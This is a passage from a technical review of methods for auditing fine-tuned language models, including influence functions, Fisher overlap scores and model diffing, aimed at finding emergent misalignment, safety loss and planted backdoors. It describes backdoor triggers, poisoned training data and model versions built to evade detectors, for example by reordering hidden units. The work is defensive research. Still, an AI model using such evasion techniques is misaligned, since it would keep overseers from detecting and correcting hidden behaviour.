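The Bayesian influence functions of Kreer and colleagues, which sample weights near the trained ones, avoid the inverse. The estimate is

influence of z on b = −Cov(L_z, b)

If L_z tends to be low for the same sampled weights that make b high, giving z more weight should raise b. When the loss is quadratic, the sampled weights have a covariance proportional to H⁻¹, so to first order the covariance of L_z and b is proportional to g_zᵀH⁻¹g_b, the expression in the classical formula.

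On an image-classification task, this method predicted the results of retraining about as well as EK-FAC. It was slightly better with small datasets and slightly worse with large ones, though EK-FAC was about five times faster. When Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a very small language model, their method did worse than EK-FAC. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling a language model's weights. Their method's main advantage is speed in larger models. For the largest Pythia models they timed, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of queries, because EK-FAC must first fit and decompose its matrices.

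The method's drawback for locating a change is that it links training examples directly to behaviour without predicting how the weights shift. An auditor could sample the weights of one layer while holding the others fixed, but this would again leave out the coupling between layers.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Betley and colleagues described this effect in 2025 as emergent misalignment. The effect is a hard test for data attribution because the training examples may look nothing like the behaviour.

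In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on four datasets: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples by their influence on "evil" or sycophantic responses, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, and fine-tuned again. A language model graded the results from 0 to 100.

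Removing the most influential examples substantially reduced the bad behaviour. Training on only the most influential 10–20% could make the model behave worse than training on the full dataset. Qwen had an "evil" score of about 1 after training on the full insecure-code dataset, and about ten times that after training on the most influential subset. For the auditor, this is good evidence that influence functions can find data responsible for a broad change in behaviour.

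The ordinary influence function in this study measured influence on the loss for particular responses. This tends to retrieve examples that resemble the response only on the surface. One test response gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. For this response, the method retrieved groups of examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Concept Influence instead sets b to the activation along a direction inside the model that represents the trait. For the same response, it retrieved examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. It also outperformed ordinary influence functions in the filtering tests, using the same EK-FAC matrices and almost the same running time.

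Some competing methods use no curvature or gradients. Vector Filter measures how strongly a training answer activates the trait direction. Projection Difference does the same, then subtracts the activation for the answer the model would have given by itself. For sycophancy in Qwen, Projection Difference was the best method on two of the four datasets, opinions and medical advice. Vector Filter took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, plus the time to fit its matrices. But Vector Filter sometimes failed completely when the data looked unlike the behaviour, as with mathematical errors that made a model "evil".

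Kowal and colleagues also tried real conversation data, of which 2–3% was toxic. Training on all of it raised Qwen2-7B's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest, the model again scored 67 for instruction following but only 0.8 for "evil", and no influence function did better.

These results are weak evidence of where in the network the change happened. For opinions and insecure code, influence scores from every fifth or sixth layer correlated at above 0.9 with scores from all layers, but for medical advice and mathematics they correlated at only 0.6 to 0.7. When a small sample of layers gives nearly the same ranking of data, a successful ranking cannot show which layers matter. Concept Influence also misses any change after the layer that contains the trait direction. In Qwen2.5-7B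 this is layer 20, and weights in later layers cannot affect activations there, so their share of the influence is zero however much fine-tuning changed them.

In a toy experiment, Kowal and colleagues tested the case where the behaviour is unknown. They gave a 33-million-parameter model a hidden trigger and compared it with the original by model diffing, which found a set of features that seemed new. Influence on those features identified the trigger examples with an average precision of about 0.95 (1 is perfect), although the method had no information about the trigger. An auditor would still need the fine-tuning data containing the trigger.

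### Different questions, different rankings

Concept Influence uses the same curvature as an ordinary influence function but often ranks the data differently, with correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that many such disagreements come from the methods estimating different quantities, not from errors. An influence estimate depends on how behaviour is measured, whether the example is removed or given more weight, and how the model then responds.

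One test used a simple classifier for which the effects of giving an example extra weight could be computed accurately. It compared the effect of a single gradient step with the effect of training to a new minimum, which the inverse Hessian describes. The two resulting rankings of examples were nearly uncorrelated. Neither contained significant approximation error, so a better approximation of the inverse Hessian could not have made them agree.

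The measure of behaviour mattered just as much in a language model. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science questions after corrupting some of the answers and some of the explanations. Measuring influence on the answer token found the corrupted answers with an average precision of 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the method, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 when measuring influence on the explanation. The explanation measure was better at finding corrupted explanations. With simple gradient similarity, for example, its average precision was 0.60, compared with 0.24 for the margin between answers. None of the methods in this experiment used K-FAC.

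They also planted a backdoor, a trigger that made the model give a wrong answer in certain contexts. TracIn, which adds up gradient similarities over checkpoints saved during training, found the poisoned examples with an average precision of 0.87 when b was the logit of the target answer, and 0.48 when b was the loss on the whole response. Gradient similarity in the finished model reached only 0.22, even with the better choice of b. Perhaps the model had learned the poisoned examples so well that their gradients were too small or too noisy to be informative. If so, K-FAC influence functions computed after training would have the same problem.

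Removing the top 10% of examples in TracIn's best ranking and retraining cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in ordinary accuracy. An experiment like this also produces two models, trained with and without the removed examples, that can be used to test a predicted weight shift. The layer-by-layer difference between their weights is a real change caused by the removed examples, and K-FAC's prediction for those examples should match it better than a prediction for randomly chosen ones.

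## Can Fisher overlap predict which fine-tuning runs damage safety?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a chat model's refusals. To check for this, an auditor could score the weight update with a Fisher matrix for safety prompts and treat a high score (a large "overlap") as a warning of damage. Springer and colleagues published the most direct test of this idea in February 2026. After full fine-tuning, their score separated all but one of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones. With LoRA, it showed no clear relation to harm.

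### How the overlap score works

Springer and colleagues started with 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels. For each weight matrix in the model, they computed the gradient of each answer's log-probability. A 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix has 4.2 million entries, and its Fisher matrix would have about 18 trillion. They therefore compressed each gradient to 4,096 numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix P, whose entries are all the same size but have random signs. The average outer product of the compressed gradients is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, F_P. They compressed the update in the same way and computed

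overlap score = (PΔ)ᵀ F_P (PΔ)

for each weight matrix, then averaged the scores within each transformer block.

Apart from the compression and a missing factor of ½, this is the Fisher score computed for one weight matrix at a time. F_P is an empirical Fisher because its gradients come from the dataset's answers. The score therefore estimates, to first order, the average squared change in the log-probability of the safe answers. Like any Fisher score, it has no sign, so an update that makes safe answers more likely can score as high as one that makes them less likely.

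The compression also adds noise. If P preserves lengths on average, the compressed version of (gᵀΔ)² has an average of about

(gᵀΔ)² + ‖g‖²‖Δ‖² / 4,096

Suppose g and Δ both have length 1 and their inner product is 0.01. The squared inner product is 0.0001, but the compression adds 0.00024 on average, so about 70% of the score does not depend on the direction of the update. When the overlap is small, the score mostly measures how far the weights moved. Springer and colleagues did not compare the score with the length of the update, so length may explain some of their results.

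### Seven datasets

They fine-tuned the instruction-following versions of Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets. Three were harmless: dialogue summaries (SamSum), 100 random instructions from Alpaca, and 100 random school math problems from GSM8K. Three others contained no openly harmful requests, but researchers had designed or selected them to cause misalignment. These were risky financial advice, bad medical advice, and Alpaca Top 100, a set of ordinary instructions whose gradients resemble those of harmful examples. The last, Pure Bad, paired harmful requests with answers that fulfilled them.

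Another language model graded the responses to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3, full | LLaMA-3.2, full | Qwen3, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, random | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
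| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Pure Bad | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

After full fine-tuning, the two sets of bad advice had overlap scores similar to Pure Bad's, and the harmless datasets scored much lower. Alpaca Top 100 made both models far more harmful, but its score did not clearly stand out from those of the harmless datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that this was due to either noise from the compression or the variety of topics in Alpaca.

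The result is more convincing for LLaMA than for Qwen. In LLaMA, full fine-tuning on harmless data raised harmfulness to 1.77 at most, while every dangerous dataset raised it to at least 3.65. In Qwen, fine-tuning on the mathematics problems alone raised it from 1.24 to 3.42, close to the 3.68 for Alpaca Top 100. If the mathematics run had a low overlap score like the other harmless datasets, as Springer and colleagues describe, this is a second case in which the score failed to predict damage. The score may track the type of training data better than the damage.

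They plot the overlap in each block but don't report a correlation between overlap and harmfulness. Seven datasets would give a rough estimate of it at best, because a rank correlation from seven points has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

They also present the score as a way to assess risk from the fine-tuning data and a precomputed Fisher matrix. But the formula includes Δ, which is known only after fine-tuning, and by then an auditor can test the model directly on the 520 requests. Overlap would be more useful for finding damage that such tests don't detect, a use this experiment did not cover.

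### The failure with LoRA

Harmfulness varied widely across the LoRA runs, so the score had large differences to detect. LLaMA's harmfulness ranged from 1.10 to 4.89, a wider range than with full fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. The first is that LoRA creates "intruder dimensions", strong new directions in the weight matrices that the original model lacked, which could make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide. The second is that LoRA's restricted form may strengthen the effects of curvature in the training loss, which the score leaves out.

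The first explanation, that the update went beyond the region where the quadratic approximation works, is plausible. Comparing the score with the exact KL divergence on the same prompts would test it. The second is hard to accept. Curvature in the training loss affects where training takes the weights, but the score uses the finished update, which already includes that effect.

### Why harmless training might become harmful

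Springer and colleagues also have a theory of how harmless data damages safety. Real updates do far more harm than the theory's initial argument about random updates suggests. That argument assumes refusals depend on only d of a model's n parameter directions, so a random update has about d/n of its squared length in those directions, a tiny fraction in a large model. In one experiment they cite, changing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while changing a random 3% made almost no difference.

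Their explanation, the Alignment Instability Condition, has three parts:

1. Nearly all the curvature of the safety Fisher matrix lies in a few directions.
2. When fine-tuning starts, the gradient of the training loss is almost perpendicular to those directions.
3. The curvature of the training loss bends the path of the weights towards them.

Let g now be the gradient of the training loss and ∇g its Hessian, both at the starting weights. If the learning rate is very small, the weights after a short training time t have moved by about

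−tg + ½t²(∇g)g

The second condition means that the first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions. The third means that the component of (∇g)g in those directions has a Fisher-weighted length of at least γ. The weights therefore move about ½γt² or more into the sensitive directions, so the Fisher score is at least ½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8. Under this fourth-power law, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so a model could seem safe for a while and then deteriorate quickly.

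The mechanism can be seen in a model with two weights, u and v, that both start at zero. The weight v is the logit of complying with a harmful request, and the training loss is −u − uv. At first, training raises only u, which has no effect on compliance. Once u is positive, raising v also lowers the loss, so v starts to rise. At t = 0.2, v is about 0.02 and the KL divergence is 0.00005 nats. At t = 0.4, v is about 0.08 and the divergence is 0.0008 nats, 16 times as much.

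If the training loss were −u + uv instead, v would fall by nearly the same amount and the model would refuse more often. The theory counts this as equal damage because it assumes the original model's behaviour is ideal and any change makes it worse.

### What the theory proves

Springer and colleagues prove that the weights drift into the sensitive directions under their three conditions, but their argument from drift to damage has a gap. Their lower bound on the damage subtracts an error term that grows as t³, and for small t this can be much larger than a term that grows as t⁴.

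The two-weight model shows that the gap matters. If the training loss is still −u − uv but the logit of complying is v + ½(v² − u²), the Fisher matrix at the start is unchanged and all three conditions still hold. The weights follow the same path, so v still rises as predicted. But the effect of u on the logit exactly cancels the effect of v, so the probability of complying never changes. The fourth-power law can therefore fail if the model's own curvature offsets the drift.

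The Fisher matrix also changes as the weights move, so its leading eigenvectors can rotate, and a direction that was harmless at the start of training may become sensitive later. Springer and colleagues therefore argue that keeping updates perpendicular to the original sensitive directions gives only temporary protection. Their proof bounds the rotation using the gap between the smallest eigenvalue they count as sensitive and the next one down. If the eigenvalues decline gradually, as they did in the related matrix that Picozzi measured, this gap is small and the bound is very loose. The result then holds only if the rotation is slow enough compared with the drift.

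Their experiments test little of this theory. The eigenvalues of F_P fell steeply in every layer, which supports the first condition, although an estimate from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues. They did not measure the initial gradient's overlap, the strength of the bending, the rotation, or how damage grew during training. A high overlap score in the finished model fits their theory, but it could also occur if the gradient pointed into the sensitive directions from the first step. In that case, the damage would initially grow as t² instead of t⁴, so scoring a series of early checkpoints could distinguish the two explanations.

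The theory requires only the product (∇g)g, not the full curvature of the training loss, which Springer and colleagues consider too computationally intensive to calculate. An auditor can estimate this product from two gradients: one at the starting weights and one after a tiny step along g.

### Overlap from the first step

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues explain side effects without any bending. They study models trained on a few examples to minimise squared error. Gradient descent moves the weights of these models mostly along directions that affect the outputs on those examples. If the same directions also affect outputs on other inputs, learning the examples has to change those outputs too.

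Suppose a model's output is the inner product of its weights with the input, and we train it to raise that output by 1 on the input (1, 0). Gradient descent changes the weights by (1, 0), so the output for (0.6, 0.8) rises by 0.6, while the output for (0, 1) stays the same. Awasthi and colleagues measure side effects by half the average squared change in output. For small updates, this is the Fisher score for a model with squared-error loss. They prove a lower bound on this score that depends on the training direction with the least overlap, so the bound weakens as the number of examples grows. Their experiments use linear and simple nonlinear models, and it isn't clear how large the bound would be for a language model.

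This account needs overlap from the start, while Springer and colleagues' second condition rules it out. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report some relevant evidence in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 256 extra safety examples, after which it gave no unsafe answers on a benchmark of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the rate of unsafe answers to 83.0%. When they instead used the 100 examples whose gradients were least similar to the gradient from harmful training data, the rate still reached 54.2%.

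Avoiding an initial conflict therefore reduced the damage but left most of it, as the bending theory would predict. The evidence is indirect because Guo and colleagues ranked examples by ordinary cosine similarity, which can miss a small component along a very sensitive direction. But with a second ranking method and a model trained on about 10,000 safety examples, the low-conflict examples did slightly more harm than random ones (70.6% against 63.4%).

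*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that models lose safety by moving along a persistent direction that early training established. An auditor could estimate such a direction once and reuse it, but would have to keep re-estimating a direction that rotated during training.

### Does safety training make refusals fragile?

Guo and colleagues also computed the largest eigenvalue of the empirical safety Fisher for each weight matrix, using 100 harmful prompts with refusals as the labels. Extra safety training reduced this eigenvalue about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then reduced it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in the final feed-forward matrix of the last layer. In a control experiment with science questions, the increase was only 1.2-fold.

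They conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests after fine-tuning, but that a fragile "routing" step near the output no longer turns that recognition into a refusal. Among other evidence, they report that starting one Llama model's answers with a refusal phrase cut the share of unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% without changing its weights.

The Fisher measurements may show a symptom of the damage more than its cause. The empirical Fisher shrinks as a model grows more confident in the labels. In the yes/no model, it rises 11.2-fold when the probability of refusal falls from 99% to 96.7%. Confidence could also explain much of the earlier hundredfold fall in the Fisher, since safety training makes refusals more certain. Confidence doesn't explain why the increase occurred only near the output.

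If confident refusals have a tiny empirical Fisher, the models with the most safety training will tend to get the lowest overlap scores, however badly fine-tuning damages them. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the rate of unsafe answers from 0% to between 60% and 86% in models with extra safety training. Overlap scores are therefore not comparable between models with different amounts of safety training.

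Guo and colleagues tested whether the last layer was responsible by copying its output from the safe model into the fine-tuned one while both processed the same prompt. This removed 96.9% of the difference in how strongly the two models preferred refusing to complying. But only a normalisation step and the conversion to logits follow the last layer, so the copy transfers nearly the whole prediction, wherever in the network fine-tuning made its changes. Restoring the last layer's weights would better test whether that layer was responsible.

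The damage was also less specific to safety than they suggest, at least in Llama. The same 100 examples lowered one Llama model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 66.5% to 52.5%, where guessing gives 25%. The results from Qwen2.5-7B are better evidence of damage specific to safety. With 256 extra safety examples, its unsafe answers rose from 0% to 72.4% after fine-tuning, while its MMLU score fell only from 74.0% to 70.9%.

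Guo and colleagues did not score any weight updates, but their finding that LoRA delayed the damage is useful for anyone who does. In the Llama model with 256 safety examples, fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised unsafe answers to 24.5% with LoRA and 85.7% with full fine-tuning, but 5,000 examples with LoRA raised them to 58.8%. A low score early in a LoRA run therefore does not rule out damage by the end of the run.

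Second, ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after the 100-example runs. The update from those ten examples must greatly change the probability of refusing, so it could score high on overlap even though it repairs the model. An auditor can avoid this confusion by also computing gᵀΔ, with g now the gradient of the log-probability of refusing, which keeps the sign of the change.

### "Fisher" weights without gradients

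Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, try to protect guard models, which screen prompts for other AI systems. During fine-tuning, they penalise changes in activations along 32 directions in each selected layer, which they choose to capture the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. They describe the weights on these directions as diagonal Fisher information, but the formula for direction u is

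weight = E[(uᵀh)²]

where h is the vector of activations. There is no gradient in this formula, so it is not Fisher information. It resembles the activation half of K-FAC, the matrix A, without the half that measures whether the activations affect the output. A direction with large activations gets a large weight even if the model's predictions don't depend on it.

Their "Fisher score" is yet another measure, based on Ronald Fisher's work on classification. It divides the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts by the spread within each group. In WildGuard, one of the three guard models they tested, the score rose from 0.97 to 1.01 after fine-tuning on Alpaca while refusals fell from 35% to 5%, so it did not predict the damage in this case.

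The penalty itself may still be useful. Fine-tuning Granite Guardian, another of the models, cut its refusal rate from 85% to 0% without the penalty and to 75% with it. These rates come from 20 prompts, so each prompt counts for five percentage points. Hossain and colleagues report no results for a penalty that weights all directions equally, so it is unclear whether their weighting helps.

### Predictions from data and activations

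Some predictors of safety damage don't need a Fisher matrix. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2026) compares a model's safety-training data with its later fine-tuning data. High similarity made the model more vulnerable, while low similarity reduced harmfulness scores by up to 10.33%. Developers can measure this similarity before any fine-tuning, but they can't compute the overlap score that early.

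In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its response to each prompt would be afterwards. Their predictions explained 22% to 52% of the variance in alignment between prompts. All their experiments used LoRA, the setting where the overlap score failed. However, the researchers predicted which prompts would produce bad answers rather than which training runs would do the most damage. Their predictions may also be accurate partly because some prompts already produced worse answers before fine-tuning.

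### What counts as damage?

Springer and colleagues present overlap as an explanation of emergent misalignment, which researchers usually detect by asking harmless questions and looking for harmful answers. Springer and colleagues instead measured how models responded to harmful requests, and the two tests can give different results.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. The model began giving misaligned answers to harmless questions, but it showed no strong sign of misalignment on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. Springer and colleagues trained smaller models on the same kind of advice and found large effects on responses to harmful requests. The model, training settings or judge could explain the difference, so a predictor that works for one model and test may not work for another.

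Rao and colleagues then alternated between training the model on risky and safe advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to cure the misalignment, and further training on risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid cure disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. Sudden turns in the direction of the LoRA weights, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment, did not consistently match the model's behaviour. So an overlap score that predicted the original results would largely have been predicting an effect of answer length.

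## How should an audit of a fine-tuned model use Fisher scores?

An audit should usually start with the several methods that compare a model before and after fine-tuning without a Fisher matrix, and turn to Fisher scores once there is a specific behaviour to locate. Researchers have tested these other methods on models with planted behaviours and found that they often reveal what was planted without any hint.

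### Reading the weight update

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) applies singular value decomposition to the update ΔW of the two weight matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the running vector that all layers read from and add to. This splits each ΔW into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by how strongly ΔW turns one into the other. The method keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix. It then runs ordinary user conversations through the model, records the range of cosine similarities between the model's activations and each direction, and flags any later input whose similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range.

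If n inputs come from the same distribution, the latest has a 1/n chance of being the highest so far along a given direction, and the same chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound guarantees a rate below 1% only after about 256,000 inputs.

They tested nine kinds of backdoored model, in which a trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests. On eight, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations, with false-positive rates below 1%. On the ninth, it flagged only 67%, although the paper's summary gives 93% to 100% for all nine. They attribute the low figure to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations. On three models trained to forget a topic, the monitor flagged 36% to 95% of conversations about that topic.

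This monitor catches a behaviour only when it occurs in the traffic. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) looks for the behaviour in advance by turning the same directions into words. The simplest way is to multiply a direction by the model's output matrix, which gives a score for every token. This works poorly in the middle of the network because later layers transform the direction, so the paper first multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates the average effect of those layers. The paper's best version of this matrix is the J++-lens.

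Researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including one in which a trigger string makes the model bring up whales. They trained one of the five in two ways and added a version of each model designed to evade detection, which gave 12 settings. In 11 of the 12, applying the J++-lens to the weight update placed a word for the hidden behaviour in the top ten out of 72,558. Some behaviours had up to 15 acceptable words, which made a high rank easier to achieve. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training examples. In a real attack the share could be much smaller, and the strongest directions might then reflect only the legitimate training.

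### Comparing activations and outputs

Narrow fine-tuning also shifts a model's activations on text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) averages this shift over the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. The researchers turn the average into words, and add it to the model's activations so that the model writes text like its fine-tuning data. A language-model agent uses the results to guess what the fine-tuning was for.

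The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The agent with access to the activation differences identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases after asking the models five questions. An agent without them did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. But the traces seem specific to narrow training. They weakened sharply when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data, and broad chat fine-tuning left few or none.

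*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares two models using only their logits. At each of the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then ranks all tokens by how often they appear on these lists. It found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture of narrow and ordinary data tested.

They also applied Diff Mining to a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 hidden biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. The model had been trained further to conceal the biases, but Diff Mining still found tokens related to at least a third of them. However, matching tokens to a list of known biases is easier than guessing the biases. For example, the token "population" is unlikely to lead an auditor to discover that the model tends to give countries' populations in parentheses. The choice of text also mattered,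 since a bias about colour words in Spanish answers showed up when they used Spanish or multilingual text.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It learns one shared list of features but gives each feature a separate output vector for each model. If a feature's vector is much longer for the fine-tuned model, fine-tuning may have added that feature. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss narrow changes because learning a rare, weak feature barely improves the reconstruction of the activations.

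*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a training term for the difference between the two models' activations and reserves some features for that difference. In all ten models with planted behaviours, the method found a feature connected to the behaviour, and the researchers checked the connection by strengthening and weakening the feature. An older variant succeeded on six of the ten, and ordinary crosscoders on five at most. The other methods' failures are misses, although the paper calls them "false positives". The paper tested for false alarms by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, and no feature stood out. This is an easy test, because identical models have no differences to explain. Comparing a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned version of itself would be a harder test.

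Even a correct feature doesn't show which weights changed. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) points out that crosscoders show what information differs at a particular layer but not where the difference arose. Transcoder adapters instead learn the change in each feed-forward block's computation, so every feature belongs to a specific block.

### Access, data and compute

| Method | Access to both models | Text | Main computation |
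|---|---|---|---|
| Weight update read as words | Weights | None, or a small sample to fit the lens | One decomposition per matrix |
| Weight update as a monitor | Weights, and activations of the fine-tuned model | Ordinary user traffic | The same, plus the model's normal forward passes |
| Activation differences | Activations | 10,000 texts, 5 tokens each | Forward passes, then an agent |
| Diff Mining | Logits | 1,000 texts, 30 tokens each | Forward passes |
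| Delta-Crosscoder | Activations | About 200 million tokens | Training an auxiliary network |
| Fisher score | Weights and gradients | Prompts that bring out the behaviour | Gradients or linearised passes |

The crosscoder uses about 4,000 times as much text as the activation-difference method, but it can compare models with different architectures. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared Llama with Qwen using 100 million pairs of activations. A Fisher score can't do this, because subtracting one model's weights from another's makes sense only if they have the same architecture. For models available only through an API, Barez and colleagues describe a method by Kempf and colleagues in which a language model compares many pairs of responses and suggests how the two models differ.

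### No head-to-head with Fisher scores

No published study appears to have tested Fisher scores and these methods on the same models. The closest is the comparison by Petrowitsch and colleagues, which covers weights, activations and outputs but no Fisher-based method. These are the ranks of the best whale-related word for four versions of the whale backdoor, where 1 is best:

| Version of the model | Weights, plain readout | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, plain readout | Diff Mining |
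|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Trained to avoid whale words without the trigger | 17 | 1 | 13,983 | 8,582 |
| Hidden units reordered and rescaled | 2,032 | 101 | 131 | 1 |
| Only the matrices that read the residual stream trained | 3,007 | 261 | 4 | 1 |

No method in the table succeeds on every version, so an auditor should use at least one method based on weights and one based on activations or outputs.

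Judging by how the evasions work, the second version would probably get a low Fisher score on ordinary text, where it behaves almost normally. The third computes exactly the same outputs as the first, but reordering the hidden units makes Δ enormous, so the quadratic formula would give a huge score to a change that has little effect on ordinary text. Training only some matrices wouldn't hide the update, because a Fisher score can include every weight.

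### Is there an unknown change?

A Fisher score is the wrong tool for discovering a behaviour nobody suspects. A score in nats gives the auditor no clue what to look for, whereas a word such as "whale" does. An auditor with both models can also compute the exact KL divergence on any prompt, and so doesn't need the approximation. The score misses any hidden trigger that is absent from the prompts.

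Diff Mining is a sensible first step because it needs only 30,000 tokens of text and no access to the models' internals. Reading the weight update comes next, since it still works when a developer has removed the traces from ordinary text. If neither finds anything, the auditor can report only that these methods found nothing, because backdoors that no method can detect are possible in principle.

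A method from Petrowitsch and colleagues may also supply the inputs that a Fisher score needs. It takes the fine-tuning updates to the matrices that read the residual stream and finds the directions to which these updates respond most strongly. It then ranks every token by how closely its activations match one of these directions. For three of the five backdoors, the trigger or a word from the triggering topic ranked first or second. These words also ranked highly in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers, so a high rank shows only that training taught the model to read the word. The auditor can add each high-ranking token to some prompts and check whether the backdoor behaviour appears. Prompts with a successful trigger are the right inputs for F.

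### Which layers or directions carry a known change?

Fisher scores are most useful for this question, but a first-order gradient estimate is a close alternative. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies the fine-tuned weights of one attention head or neuron into the base model and measures how much of the new behaviour appears. There are too many neurons to test this way, so the paper screens them with the first-order estimate. It multiplies each weight's change by the gradient of the behaviour measure b for that weight, then sums the products over the neuron's weights. This sum is the neuron's share of gᵀΔ, where g is the gradient of b and Δ is the change in the weights.

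An auditor should compute both this share and the Fisher score. A component with a large share of gᵀΔ and a small Fisher score probably changes flattery without changing much else. If the Fisher score is large and the share is near zero, the component probably changes something other than flattery.

Sun and colleagues found that the weight changes relevant to instruction following were mostly in early layers, while heads in the middle layers collected and passed on the result. Methods that copy activations can make such middle layers look like the source. However, Sun and colleagues measured the behaviour as the similarity between the activations at one chosen layer and an instruction-following direction, so changes in later layers can't affect their measure.

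Fisher information can also improve on a plain decomposition of the weight update. With K-FAC's matrices G and A, a layer's score is exactly half the sum of the squared singular values of

G^½ ΔW A^½

where G^½ and A^½ are matrix square roots. The plain decomposition is the special case in which G and A are identity matrices. Each singular value of the weighted matrix belongs to one pair of directions, so the scores add up with no cross terms. Unlike the shares of F's eigenvectors, they also stay the same when someone rescales the layer's inputs or outputs.

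Suppose an update has two such pairs, with plain singular values of 1 and 0.3. On the auditor's prompts, the average squared activation is 0.01 along the first pair's input direction and 4 along the second's. If the outputs are equally sensitive to both pairs (G is the identity), the scores are ½ × 1² × 0.01 = 0.005 and ½ × 0.3² × 4 = 0.18, so the weighting reverses the ranking.

Whether moving the first pair down is an improvement depends on the prompts. If the pair responds to ordinary words that are rare and unimportant, the auditor was right to move it down. If it responds to a trigger missing from the prompts, the weighted decomposition has hidden a backdoor that the plain one would have revealed. To use a Fisher score, an auditor therefore needs either a suspected behaviour or inputs that bring the behaviour out.

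### Which training data caused it?

Identifying the training examples behind a behaviour requires the training data and a method such as influence functions. Fisher scores and other comparisons of two models cannot do this. An auditor without the data can still learn its subject by adding the difference between the two models' activations to the fine-tuned model's activations, which makes it write text similar to its fine-tuning data.

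The amount of fine-tuning data on a subject is a poor guide to how much that subject changed the model. Zhong and Raghunathan used a language model to describe the directions they found in OLMo 7B, a model with public training data. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the fine-tuning examples they sampled, but none of the descriptions mentioned politics. Midjourney, an image generator, appeared in only about 0.1% of the examples, yet the descriptions of three directions mentioned it.

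### Fixing the behaviour and the prompts

Once auditors suspect a behaviour, they should choose b and the prompts before computing any scores. Otherwise they can too easily pick whichever version gives the neatest ranking. For the flattering model, b can again be the log-probability of praise minus that of criticism on prompts with bad arguments. A second set of prompts with good arguments helps to interpret the result. If praise rises equally on both sets, the model has become more positive in general, which is a different finding from flattery.

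Auditors should split the prompts for bad arguments into three separate groups, one for computing the scores, one for recomputing them as a check, and one for measuring the effect of restoring weights. Otherwise, a ranking that fits only one group of prompts could do well on the final test.

### Scoring at both models

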